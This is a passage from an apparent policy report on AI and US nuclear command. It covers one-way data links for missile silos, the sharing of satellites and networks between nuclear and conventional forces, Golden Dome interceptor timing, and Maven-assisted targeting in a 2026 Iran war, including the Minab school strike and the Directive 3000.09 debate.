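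### Isolation by design

Engineers can isolate a modern digital system as thoroughly as an old one. The simplest tool is a one-way link, often called a data diode, which has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and only a light sensor at the other. No data can travel back through the link, whatever software the computers run.

The drawback is that the receiver cannot confirm that a message has arrived or ask for it again. The sender can make up for this by sending each message several times. If each copy has an independent 1 in 100 chance of being garbled, three copies will all fail only once in a million times.

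A launch centre could use a one-way link to send equipment readings to a maintenance office without letting the office's computers send anything in. The centre still has to receive orders, but designers can restrict the form those messages take. A 16-bit message has only 65,536 possible values, so a tester can try every one. A 1,000-character message in ordinary language has far too many, so testing can't rule out that one of them makes the receiving program misbehave. This is a reason to keep chat-style software away from the path that carries orders, even on a private network.

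Designers can also keep programs short, as the old machines forced them to. If testing left one fault in every 1,000 lines of code, a 10,000-line program would have 10 faults left and a 10-million-line program would have 10,000. New computers do not force programs to be short, so someone has to set a limit on length and enforce it, perhaps through nuclear certification, the formal process that clears equipment for nuclear missions.

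Little is public about the requirements for Sentinel's software. The requirements for NC3 in general are easier to find, but they mostly call for assessments and reviews. The Pentagon must assess every year how well NC3 would withstand cyberattacks. The defence law for fiscal 2022 ordered an independent review of nuclear weapons, NC3 and warning systems to prevent cyber weaknesses from leading to an unauthorized launch, and the law for fiscal 2024 required a plan for cyber defence. As the Congressional Research Service describes them, none of these laws requires one-way links, separate networks or a limit on the amount of software.

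The president might have to order a nuclear launch from Air Force One, and Boeing is converting two aircraft to replace the current one. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that, according to program officials, the contract excluded cybersecurity requirements. The Air Force plans to check the cockpit electronics in 2028 and 2029, the same years in which Boeing expects to deliver the planes. Fixing any weaknesses that late would be expensive, and the government would pay for the engineering work. The aircraft's nuclear communications may still be secure, because the Air Force intends to upgrade the communication systems after delivery.

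Isolating a system also does not guarantee that its equipment is sound when it arrives. Hays points out that digital systems need secure supply chains in a way that the old analog ones did not. A private fibre network would not protect against a hidden flaw in a chip that the Air Force had installed.

### What happens while the replacements are late

Because Sentinel is late, the Air Force may have to keep Minuteman III in service through 2050, 14 years longer than planned. GAO found in July 2026 that major weapon programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver anything usable. Much of the old separation in the silos could therefore last another two decades, whatever the Pentagon decides about AI.

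Keeping Minuteman in service that long will be difficult. The Air Force test-launches several of the missiles a year, which uses up parts, and some parts may no longer be available. GAO's *ICBM Modernization* (2025) found that the Air Force had no plan for managing the risks of the transition. A Senate committee's bill would cut the Air Force secretary's travel budget by 15% until Congress receives an overdue plan for maintaining Minuteman, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*.

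Temporary repairs could weaken the old systems' isolation from networks before any replacement arrives. When original parts run out, the easiest substitute may be commercial equipment with network ports and far more computing power than the job needs. Engineers can disable the ports, but someone has to remember to require it.

There is a hint from SACCS that this is a real possibility. In 2016 the Pentagon expected to finish replacing the whole system by 2020, yet in late 2019 the Air Force was still seeking a replacement. Rossi acknowledged that the Air Force had meanwhile changed SACCS to enable "speed or connectivity", but would not give details. He may have meant a faster connection over the same private lines, which would leave the system isolated, or a link to something new. There is no comparable public evidence for the Minuteman launch centres.

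The changeover itself could create new connections. If Sentinel arrives in the early 2030s and the last Minuteman retires in 2050, the two will operate side by side for well over a decade. Commanders will want a single picture of the whole force, so somebody will probably have to build software that collects data from both systems. Unless it uses one-way links, that software could become a path from the new system into the old one.

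One advantage of the delay is that the Air Force can still limit what Sentinel's software may do and connect to, because it and its contractor had not settled the software design as of February. The Air Force could also use the time to make room for AI, and Hegseth's January memo, which treats certification as a possible obstacle to speed, encourages that. The new approval is a good time to set limits, because writing them into a contract costs much less than rebuilding finished launch centres.

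## Joint command networks and their links to nuclear command

Limits on Sentinel's software would help keep AI out of missile silos, but nuclear command also depends on satellites, radars and aircraft that conventional forces use every day. The Pentagon is trying to connect its conventional forces so they can share data, and to use AI for much of the sorting. Because nuclear and conventional command share equipment, AI could come to influence nuclear command without anyone deciding that it should.

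### Sense, make sense, act

The effort began in 2019 as Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or JADC2, which covers land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. In 2023 the Pentagon added allies to the plan and renamed it Combined JADC2, or CJADC2. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) describes it as a concept to guide what the armed services buy, rather than a single system. At present, analysts in an operations centre often read data off several screens and type it into another system, which GAO calls the "swivel chair" approach.

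Pentagon officials compare the command network they want to Uber, according to USNI News' *Report to Congress on Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2022). Uber uses data from riders' and drivers' phones to match them. In the military version, a commander with a target takes the place of the rider, and the ships, aircraft and missile batteries that could hit the target take the place of the drivers.

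The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022) divides command and control into "sense", "make sense" and "act". If an enemy missile launcher were driving toward a coast, for example, a drone, a satellite and an allied ship might each sense something and report it in a common format. To make sense of the reports, software would work out that all three concern the same vehicle, identify it and predict where it is going. To act, a commander would decide what to do and the network would carry the order to a ship's crew.

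AI is mainly for the middle step, because people cannot read everything the sensors collect. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) place AI at that step, "at the heart of the approach". The last step also gets faster because the strategy calls for "pre-approved, event-driven, bundled authorities", under which a senior commander would decide in advance what subordinates may do if certain events occur. Conventional commanders have long given orders of this kind. For nuclear weapons, such orders would come close to the automated response that Lowther and McGiffin proposed, but nothing in the public strategy suggests that use.

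By April 2025 the Pentagon had made uneven progress. It had originally promised to connect "every sensor-to-every shooter", but a senior Air Force official told GAO that this was now widely seen as unrealistic. In October 2024 it settled on 12 functions instead, such as tracking targets continuously and generating and choosing courses of action. But it had no framework for deciding which projects served those functions or for measuring progress, and officials at several combatant commands could not explain how their projects fitted in. The Pentagon had requested more than $1.4 billion for the work in fiscal 2025.

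The Pentagon's AI office has had more success with its experiments, which it runs about every three months to try new ways of combining live data on working networks. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, said that methods from one experiment let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in a day. So parts of the military have become faster, even though the single network does not exist.

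In July 2026 GAO still listed all three of its recommendations as open: set up a framework, share lessons from the experiments and deal with the main obstacles. CJADC2 was therefore closer to a collection of partly connected projects than to one network, although Hegseth's push for rapid adoption of AI could speed up the work.

Secrecy is one obstacle to joint command networks. The military keeps data of different classification levels on different networks, and officials told GAO that moving data between them caused some of the longest delays. For nuclear command, this separation is useful because it keeps conventional programs away from nuclear data. Anyone who removes it to speed up conventional war should check what other access it was preventing.

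### What "integrate" has meant

The fourth of the 2022 strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command with JADC2. The public summary gives it one sentence, in which the Pentagon promises to "collaborate and integrate" the two "where appropriate". Janes (2021) reported that the classified version would explain how JADC2 would apply to the nuclear arsenal. Outsiders have to infer what this integration involves from officials' remarks and the programs themselves.

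According to C4ISRNET, Admiral Charles Richard, then head of STRATCOM, told the Senate in March 2022 that a subset of JADC2 was for nuclear command and that conventional links could give nuclear command extra routes. He said parts of nuclear command would still have to meet a higher standard. He did not consider full separation of the two realistic, saying, "We never have, and we will never be able to achieve that."

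The programs since then look more modest than "integrate" suggests. GAO listed the nuclear command system as one of many separate efforts whose contribution to CJADC2 was unclear, and nuclear forces do not appear in any of the 12 functions. Hays wrote in January 2026 that CJADC2 focused on conventional operations and that the Air Force had not formally brought its part, the Advanced Battle Management System, into nuclear operations. But he thought its tools for detecting threats and sharing data were directly relevant to nuclear command. On the public evidence, integration has mostly meant sharing equipment and some data, though classified programs may go further.

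### Which way the data flows

Data flowing into nuclear command can mislead a president, while data flowing out can help a conventional commander without creating that risk. Links that can carry orders matter most, although an order must also pass the checks at the receiving end.

| Link | Out of nuclear command | Into nuclear command | Could a nuclear order travel this way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication satellites | Nuclear and conventional messages share the satellite | Same | Yes, and real ones would |
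| Warning sensors | Missile tracks for missile defence | Tracks from missile-defence radars | No |
| Planning data | Data and analysis for other commands | Probably the positions and plans of conventional forces | No |
| Bombers | The aircraft's position and condition | Targets and enemy air defences | Yes, to the crew, by a separate coded message |

**Communication satellites.** The AEHF satellites are certified for nuclear use, but Hays reports that conventional forces are their main users. Encryption keeps nuclear and conventional messages separate. A program on the conventional side could not produce a valid launch order without the codes that crews check, but it could interfere with an order's delivery. The Pentagon is designing the replacement satellites so that they can use AI later, possibly to manage traffic and respond to jamming. Hays lists software that reroutes communications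 and accidentally leaves out key people as a medium risk for nuclear command. The order would then be genuine, but the president might have given it without hearing from an adviser who could have changed his mind.

GPS satellites are another shared system, because they help guide American conventional weapons and also carry most of the sensors that detect nuclear explosions. An enemy who destroyed the satellites to make those weapons less accurate would also weaken leaders' ability to know whether a nuclear weapon had gone off.

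**Warning sensors.** The old early-warning radars now also support missile defence, so their data goes to interceptor crews. Radars built for missile defence, in places such as Japan and South Korea and on Navy ships, in turn supply tracks that are useful for warning. These links help shape what the president believes when he decides whether to order a launch, though none of them can carry the order itself.

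**Planning data.** STRATCOM runs a project called Global Data Integration, which GAO describes as providing data, analysis and communications to other commands. Its planners presumably also need to know where conventional forces are, at least to avoid hitting them. Through a shared database, AI output could easily reach nuclear planning with no record of its origin, as Shanahan feared. If image-recognition software mistakes a convoy of fuel trucks for mobile missile launchers leaving their base, a nuclear planner may see only a report that the enemy is dispersing its missiles.

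Some aircraft, such as the B-52 bomber, can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making* (Bahney and Péczeli, 2021) counts such aircraft and missiles as one of three main ways in which nuclear and conventional forces mix. A B-52 crew can receive a conventional target through a joint network, but needs an authenticated presidential order to use a nuclear weapon. The greater danger is probably that an enemy who detects approaching bombers cannot tell what they are carrying. A network that lets commanders redirect bombers faster gives the enemy less time to find out.

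### Entanglement

Entanglement is the sharing of sensors, satellites or networks between nuclear and conventional missions. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made the best-known case against it in *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018), arguing that conventional weapons could increasingly threaten shared command systems, even those far from the fighting.

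An attack on a shared system can have a purely conventional purpose. Suppose China and the United States are fighting over Taiwan, and China disables an AEHF satellite to disrupt the American fleet. The attack also cuts one of the routes a president would use to reach nuclear forces. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton 2019) calls this an "incidental attack". American leaders would know that the satellite had stopped working, but not why.

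*Escalation through Entanglement* sets out three ways in which such an attack could lead to nuclear war:

- The victim fears that it is about to lose the ability to use its nuclear forces, and uses them while it can.
- It takes the attack for preparation for a nuclear strike. Acton calls this "misinterpreted warning".
- It believes that it can still reduce the damage of a nuclear war, for example by destroying enemy missiles before launch, but only while its sensors and links survive. This is the "damage-limitation window".

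The last of these does not require a misunderstanding, because a president could know exactly why China attacked the satellite and still feel pressure to act before losing more.

Acton expected new conventional weapons to make entanglement worse. If the United States fired conventional gliders at Russia, Russia would probably need its warning satellites to detect them, so American commanders would have a reason to attack those satellites in a conventional war. Russia Matters' *Entanglement* describes a similar view in Russia, that Russia would feel bound to attack the satellites NATO's precision weapons depend on, even though some of them also serve nuclear forces.

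AI adds to the problem by speeding up targeting. A program that ranks targets by their effect on the battle could put a shared radar near the top of its list unless its data include the radar's nuclear role. A staff that approves ten times as many targets a day has less time to notice that role. Commanders can give the program a list of sites it must not propose, but the list depends on their knowledge of the enemy's nuclear command, which the enemy keeps secret.

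### Whether more routes make nuclear command safer

In *Unraveling Entanglement*, a RAND report for the Air Force command in charge of silo missiles and bombers, Snyder and Blanc (2023) argue that these fears are overstated. They found that American nuclear and conventional systems had never been fully separate. During the Cold War the military built a few links for nuclear use alone but regarded any system that could carry a nuclear order as available for it. Some sharing is also unavoidable, because warning sensors generally cannot tell a nuclear missile from a conventional one. Even if the United States separated the two completely, its enemies could not verify that without constant, intrusive inspections.

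Their positive argument is that extra routes make the president harder to cut off. Suppose nuclear command has two dedicated links, each with a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a war. If failures are unrelated, the chance of losing both is 1 in 100, and adding three conventional links, each with a 3 in 10 chance of failing, reduces the chance of losing every link to about 1 in 3,700. If all three conventional links also depend on one piece of network software that has a 1 in 5 chance of failing, the chance is about 1 in 450. The additional links still help, but the shared software makes losing every link about eight times as likely.

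The military can add these links without adding AI. A satellite can relay an encrypted message without interpreting it, and new routes for orders don't require new sources of data. Richard's case for redundancy is therefore a good reason to share communications, but not to use a conventional program's assessments in nuclear warning.

Snyder and Blanc also see a drawback to having many routes. If losing one satellite matters less, an enemy has less reason not to attack it. The president could then lose links one at a time, in a pattern nobody expected, and escalate too early for fear of losing the rest. They recommend that the military work out beforehand how the system would degrade under attack and tell leaders what to expect. This would take few resources and would also help guard against misinterpreted warnings.

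The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Snyder and Blanc concede that anti-satellite, cyber and long-range precision weapons threaten nuclear command in ways they did not during the Cold War, which is the core of Acton's argument. Acton's main remedy is for officials to understand the danger, and he suggests making one senior official responsible for it. They differ on the starting point. Acton wrote that cost-cutting since the Cold War had left American nuclear command with fewer spare routes, and if he is right, the redundancy that makes sharing safe has to be rebuilt first. Snyder and Blanc found no sign that Cold War planners had chosen their systems with this kind of escalation in mind, but that is less reassuring than it seems, because planners can overlook a danger that exists.

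### Golden Dome

Golden Dome is the Trump administration's plan to defend the United States against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles. The Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 includes $9.4 billion for it, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. The most ambitious part would put interceptors in orbit to destroy missiles in the boost phase, while their rockets are still burning. At that stage a missile is bright, has not yet released its warheads or decoys, and can be destroyed with one hit.

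The boost phase lasts only about three to five minutes, so any time a person spends deciding shortens the distance an interceptor can cover. Suppose the rocket burns for three minutes, the satellites need 45 seconds to detect it and work out its path, and the interceptor flies at 5 km per second. An interceptor that fires at once has 135 seconds and can reach a missile 675 km away. Satellites in low orbit move constantly, so the system needs enough of them to keep one within reach of every launch site. The number required is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the reach.

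| Time a person takes to approve | Interceptor's reach | Interceptors needed, compared with automatic firing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 675 km | 1 |
| 30 seconds | 525 km | 1.7 times as many |
| 60 seconds | 375 km | 3.2 times as many |
| 90 seconds | 225 km | 9 times as many |

Allowing a minute for human judgment would thus more than triple the size of the most expensive part of the system. This is a much stronger argument for automation than any that applies to nuclear retaliation, because an interceptor is useless if it waits, while a retaliatory missile on a submarine can still be used later. The likely compromise is that a person would switch on automatic firing in a crisis and supervise it, which would put the human on the loop.

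A mistaken interception would still be serious. The rocket might be carrying a satellite, and destroying the rocket would be an American attack from space on another nuclear power, possibly over that country's territory. Such a mistake would be most dangerous in a crisis, which is when the system would be on.

Golden Dome also depends on some of the same data as nuclear warning. Infrared satellites detect rockets for both. The low-orbit satellites that the Space Development Agency is building to follow gliders are meant to guide interceptors as well as warn of attack, and their tracking data could feed into nuclear warning. A conventional war would give enemies a further reason to attack these satellites.

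Missile defence and attack warning also call for different standards of proof. If letting a nuclear warhead through would be a thousand times worse than shooting down a harmless rocket, it makes sense to fire an interceptor whenever the chance of a real attack is above about 1 in 1,000. Nobody would want a president to launch nuclear missiles on those odds. But officers who learned that Golden Dome had fired at 20 missiles might take this as confirmation of an attack, even though the decision to fire would rest on the same satellite reports, judged by a looser standard. One remedy is to send the warning crews the tracking data but not the defence program's judgment of whether it shows an attack.

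Merging sensor data could do more harm than sharing it. Hays describes a future missile defence, planned under CJADC2, in which AI would assign radars and satellites to targets and combine their data, so that one unit could fire using another's sensors. He expects this to reduce false alarms, and for interceptor crews it probably would. But warning crews need to see satellite and radar data separately, because a single combined track would prevent the kind of comparison that exposed the 1979 false alarm.

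### Data from uncertified satellites

The SBIRS satellites that first report a missile launch today are nuclear-certified, but many newer satellites that could contribute to warning, including commercial ones, are not. Hays thinks a SBIRS report alone might be enough to wake the president, and asks how much weight officers should give to lower-quality data from large networks of cheaper satellites. He has no answer, and writes that the military is deploying these networks faster than anyone is resolving the question.

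Suppose, for example, that in a tense week the chance of a nuclear attack in any given hour is 1 in 100,000, and that the certified satellites detect almost every attack but give a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 hours. Over 100,000 such hours, they would report about one real attack and ten false ones, so about 9% of the reports would be genuine. The officers then look at the uncertified satellites, which detect 90% of real attacks.

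| What the uncertified satellites report | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| An attack, and they are wrong 1 time in 100 | 90% |
| An attack, and they are wrong 1 time in 10 | 47% |
| An attack, but a shared filter repeats the first satellites' error | 9% |
| Nothing | About 1% |

In the first three rows, the officers receive the same message, which could mean anything from a near-certain attack to no new information. They can tell which row they are in only if someone has measured how often the cheap satellites are wrong and whether they go wrong for the same reasons as the certified ones. Certification provides some of this knowledge, and more data from satellites with unknown error rates does not replace that knowledge.

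A report of no detection is easier to use, because in this example it lowers the chance of an attack to about 1% whether the uncertified satellites are wrong 1 time in 10 or 1 in 100. A cautious rule would therefore let officers use uncertified data to doubt a warning but not to confirm one. An enemy could exploit this rule, since cheap commercial satellites may be easier to hack or jam, and silencing them could make a real attack look like a false alarm. Officers would need to know that the satellites were working and looking at the right place before they relied on a lack of detections. They could also use a report from the uncertified satellites only to decide where to point a certified sensor, which would do little harm if the report were wrong.

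## AI and the pace of conventional command

An officer judging a nuclear warning has good reason to wait for sensors with known error rates. In a conventional war waiting often costs more, and American commanders already act on data that software has sorted and ranked for them. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with help from the Maven Smart System, a program from the software company Palantir that finds targets, ranks them and suggests weapons. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, calls this ten times what was possible before Maven, in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

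The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones filmed far more than its analysts could watch. An executive at Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. U.S. Central Command struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria one night in February 2024. According to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths, the command's technology chief then made the first public statement that Maven had helped find the targets of particular strikes.

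### Why speed pays in conventional war

A missile launcher on a truck can fire, pack up and drive away. If it travels at 40 km/h in an unknown direction, it could be anywhere within about 140 square km after ten minutes and about 1,260 square km after half an hour. The search area grows with the square of the time, so a staff that responds three times as fast has a ninth of the ground to search.

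Speed also matters against large drone attacks. Suppose an air-defence crew detects a wave of drones 15 km away, approaching at 180 km/h, so the crew has five minutes to respond. If firing takes ten seconds per drone and an officer needs another 20 to approve each shot, the crew can engage ten drones. If the officer instead takes 20 seconds to approve the whole wave at once, the crew can engage 28.

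Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator, and the drone must then guide itself to the target or miss. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that self-guidance over the last stretch raised the success rate of Ukrainian drones from 10–20% to 70–80%. Every Ukrainian company that spoke to Livingstone (2026) for *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* said that an operator always makes the final decision to strike. If the enemy is jamming the link, though, the operator has to decide before the drone loses contact, and cannot call it back if a civilian car then pulls up.

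In September Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would bring the services' scattered drone programs under one four-star commander in a new Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it should start operating by October 2027. Such a command needs a law, but the officials setting it up wrote that Hegseth could delegate powers he already has if Congress does not pass one.

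### One target, from sensor to strike

Maven displays drone video, satellite images, radar signals and intercepted communications on a single map. Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024. If image-recognition software detects a truck-mounted launcher leaving its shelter in southern Iran, for example, it draws a yellow box around the truck, and an analyst confirms or corrects the label.

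The truck then goes on a list. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders can ask for targets of a certain type, such as radar stations or senior officers, ranked by strategic importance. Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, became part of Maven in late 2024. It lets staff ask questions in ordinary language and can look for patterns in thousands of detections.

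Accounts of Claude's role in Iran differ. The Decoder wrote that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helps identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers and does not directly create targets. The two accounts may describe the same thing, since a point of interest becomes a target once an officer accepts it.

Maven also proposes weapons. To hit the launcher, it might compare a drone overhead with a ship offshore by distance, fuel and time to strike. An officer picks one and can order the strike from the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to another by hand. After the strike, the officer watches the result on the sensor feeds. Klare reports that the system can review damage assessments and produce new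 target lists within minutes.

In this sequence a person acts at least three times, to confirm the label, choose the weapon and give the order. But the officer who gives the order chooses from Maven's list and may never look at the original images. A mistake in a damage report can also put a destroyed launcher, or whatever stood next to it, back on the list.

### Staff, tempo and time per target

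The Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024. An assessment that CSIS quotes found that about 20 people using the system matched the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000.

The saving may not leave more time for judgment. Drew Cukor, the retired colonel who first directed Project Maven, said in March that staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If that was true of the 2003 cell, its 2,000 people did as much analysis as 60 full-time analysts. Even if Maven did all the collecting, a cell of 20 would have a third as much time to think about each target. Cukor's percentages are rough, but they suggest that the Army used some of the saved time to cut staff.

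The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, or about 340 a day. CSIS estimated that the campaign settled into 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks, according to an AFP story carried by Al-Monitor (2026). Maven alone does not explain this pace, which also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range. Planners also probably chose many of the first day's targets long before the war.

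The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell AFP how Maven had performed in Iran, and public accounts do not include how long officers spent on each target. The table gives a rough idea of how long they could have spent, assuming that ten people are on duty around the clock and that one of them reviews each target. The last row uses 1,000 targets an hour, the number Maven can put forward according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*.

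| Pace | Targets | Time per target |
|---|---|---|
| Iran after three weeks | 400 a day | 36 minutes |
| Iran on the first day | 1,000 a day | 14 minutes |
| Maven's maximum output | 1,000 an hour | 36 seconds |

Central Command surely had more than ten reviewers, so the American pace alone did not rule out careful checking. But reviewers run out of time if commanders try to use everything the software can produce.

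Six Israeli officers told +972 Magazine in April 2024 about Lavender, a program that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. The magazine reported that early in the war, officers spent about 20 seconds on each person, mostly checking that the target was a man, although they knew the program was wrong about 10% of the time. The officers said their superiors kept pressing them for more targets. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts examined each target independently.

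### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles also hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths, and a UN mission counted 157. Most of the dead were children.

*五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), summarizes findings that American officials described to reporters about a strike on an Iranian primary school. The building had once been part of a military base, but commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

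In March, officials told the *New York Times* that ordinary human error had probably caused the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, and Semafor's sources gave a similar account in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. But by September, officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review had listed overreliance on AI among the failures, according to a Bloomberg investigation relayed in Torpey's *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026). Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it. In late October, the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

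These explanations are compatible. Some people failed to update the database, and others relied on software to catch the mistake. This was a form of automation bias in which the staff took the absence of a warning from Maven to mean that the data were current.

It is harder to say how much haste contributed. The record had been wrong for years, and a slower staff might have used it too. But a school building does not move, so a planner could have ordered a new photograph weeks earlier. The reasons for speed apply to the launcher on the truck, which can drive away. When one staff works through both kinds of target on one list, a fixed building can get the same few minutes as the launcher, although the staff would lose little by taking time to check it again.

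The case is also evidence that separation does not always make command safer. If the analyst's system had been connected to the main database, the planners might have learned that the building was a school.

Maven's accuracy is uncertain. Military Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as poor visibility. Image recognition has improved since then, so today's version is probably more accurate. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour, but cites no measurement of accuracy. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The rise in deaths is weaker evidence against Maven than the title suggests, because campaigns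 differ in their targets and intensity. But it is fair to ask those who promise greater precision for evidence.

### Directive 3000.09 and the orders of 2026

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It requires designers to ensure that the people in charge of a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to its use.

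*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary by three lawyers on the annual defence law, draws on the Congressional Research Service to explain that the phrase does not require manual control. An officer could assess an area and decide to send in a weapon, which would then choose its own targets there. New autonomous weapons normally need senior officials' approval before development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews for an urgent military need, though the Pentagon must now tell Congress within 30 days.

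The directive has little effect on Maven, because it regulates weapons and Maven only recommends targets to people. The directive requires those who authorize the use of a weapon to act with "appropriate care" but sets no minimum time. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough when software shortens the time anyone has to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

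Until this year, AI companies' own terms also limited what the military could do with their models. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to make vendors accept "any lawful use" of their products (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. In February and March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which obliges contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and Trump gave federal agencies six months to stop using it. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, with mixed results. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to provide their technology on classified networks.

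The dispute made the directive more important, because limits that vendors can no longer write into contracts have to come from law or Pentagon policy. On 5 June, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gives Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and requires him to review it every year. The memorandum also requires agencies to prevent companies from disabling or altering AI systems that troops depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that many people read this last rule as a response to Anthropic.

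The 90 days ran out on 3 September. As of early December there was no reliable report that the Pentagon had issued the new directive, so the 2023 version is still the latest public text. In July, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for modest changes, because people cannot agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. Congress may settle some of this itself. The House's draft defence law would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require it to identify the people responsible for each use of force. The Senate's draft would write detailed requirements for human supervision into law.

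### China and Russia

Much less is public about China's and Russia's command software. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe a concept China hopes to put into practice, called multi-domain precision warfare, in which a network would use AI to find weak points in an American force and direct strikes against them. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University studied Chinese military journals for a 2024 report and found that many Chinese experts doubted their forces had good enough data, networks and testing to do this.

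The public evidence on Russia is mostly about weapons. Ukraine's military intelligence said in 2025 that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could search for and choose targets by itself, using a commercially made AI computer. We can infer little from this about how Russian headquarters choose targets. In his June memorandum, Trump accuses America's competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but gives no examples.

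### Whether conventional practice predicts nuclear practice

One reason to expect AI to spread from conventional to nuclear command is that they share tools. CSIS lists combatant commands among Maven's users without naming them, so STRATCOM, which is a combatant command, may be one of them. In March, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a permanent program and called for AI-enabled decisions to be the "cornerstone" of CJADC2. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion program. Once every headquarters has the same software, nuclear planners would probably use it unless they had a reason not to.

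Conventional and nuclear command also share people. An officer who spent 2026 approving Maven's suggestions may be planning nuclear options two years later, and will bring the same sense of how much checking is normal. This could affect nuclear planning even if no rule changed. The staff who expected Maven to flag old data in Iran could carry that assumption to a new post more easily than the military could move the equipment.

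In one documented case, the conventional push for AI has already affected a nuclear rule. Trump's June memorandum, which was meant to speed up AI across national security, rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and its associated guidance. That guidance had barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from the loop in actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Nothing in the new memorandum suggests that removing this restriction was its purpose. Congress's policy statement on nuclear safeguards still stands, and a classified annex to the memorandum may contain a replacement.

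The strongest counterargument is that the reasons for speed mostly do not apply to nuclear retaliation. Submarines can strike back days after an attack, and cities and bases do not move. Jamming is a serious threat to the transmission of a launch order, but the remedy is a better link to the crew, since a missile that chose its own target would not help.

Two tasks in nuclear war involve the same time pressure as conventional operations. A planner who wants to destroy an enemy's mobile nuclear launchers before they fire must search an area that grows with time, like an officer hunting a truck in Iran, and has the same reason to want Maven. In missile defence, as in the drone attack, an officer who approves each interception separately will run out of time. If conventional habits spread to nuclear forces, they will probably appear first in these two tasks, well before anyone automates retaliation.

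Nuclear decisions are also too rare for trust in a program to build up through repeated use. Central Command's staff processed 13,000 targets in 38 days and could check the result of each strike. If Maven kept being right, they would check it less. No president has ever had to respond to a real nuclear attack, and STRATCOM officers see a program's advice about one only in exercises. This should slow the growth of misplaced trust, but it also means nobody would learn from experience that the trust was misplaced.

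Nuclear and conventional command also have different rules. Palantir can add a feature to Maven and have it in use across the military soon afterwards, but equipment used to transmit or carry out a nuclear order must be certified, and the order needs valid codes. The nuclear rules protect the launch much better than the planning before it. A program that only helps a planner rank targets is not connected to a weapon, so it may reach nuclear staffs without comparable review.

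So far there is little sign of a spillover into nuclear operations, which Scharre and Depp judged a low priority for the Pentagon four months into the Iran war. But four months is a short time. Project Maven took about seven years from its founding to the first strikes that Central Command publicly credited it with supporting, and two more to reach 1,000 targets in a day. A better test would be whether STRATCOM's planners now use Maven or something like it to choose and rank nuclear targets, but outsiders cannot see that. The Senate's draft law would not stop them, because it bans AI from launch decisions but does not cover nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to address in a separate bill.

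## AI in each function of nuclear command

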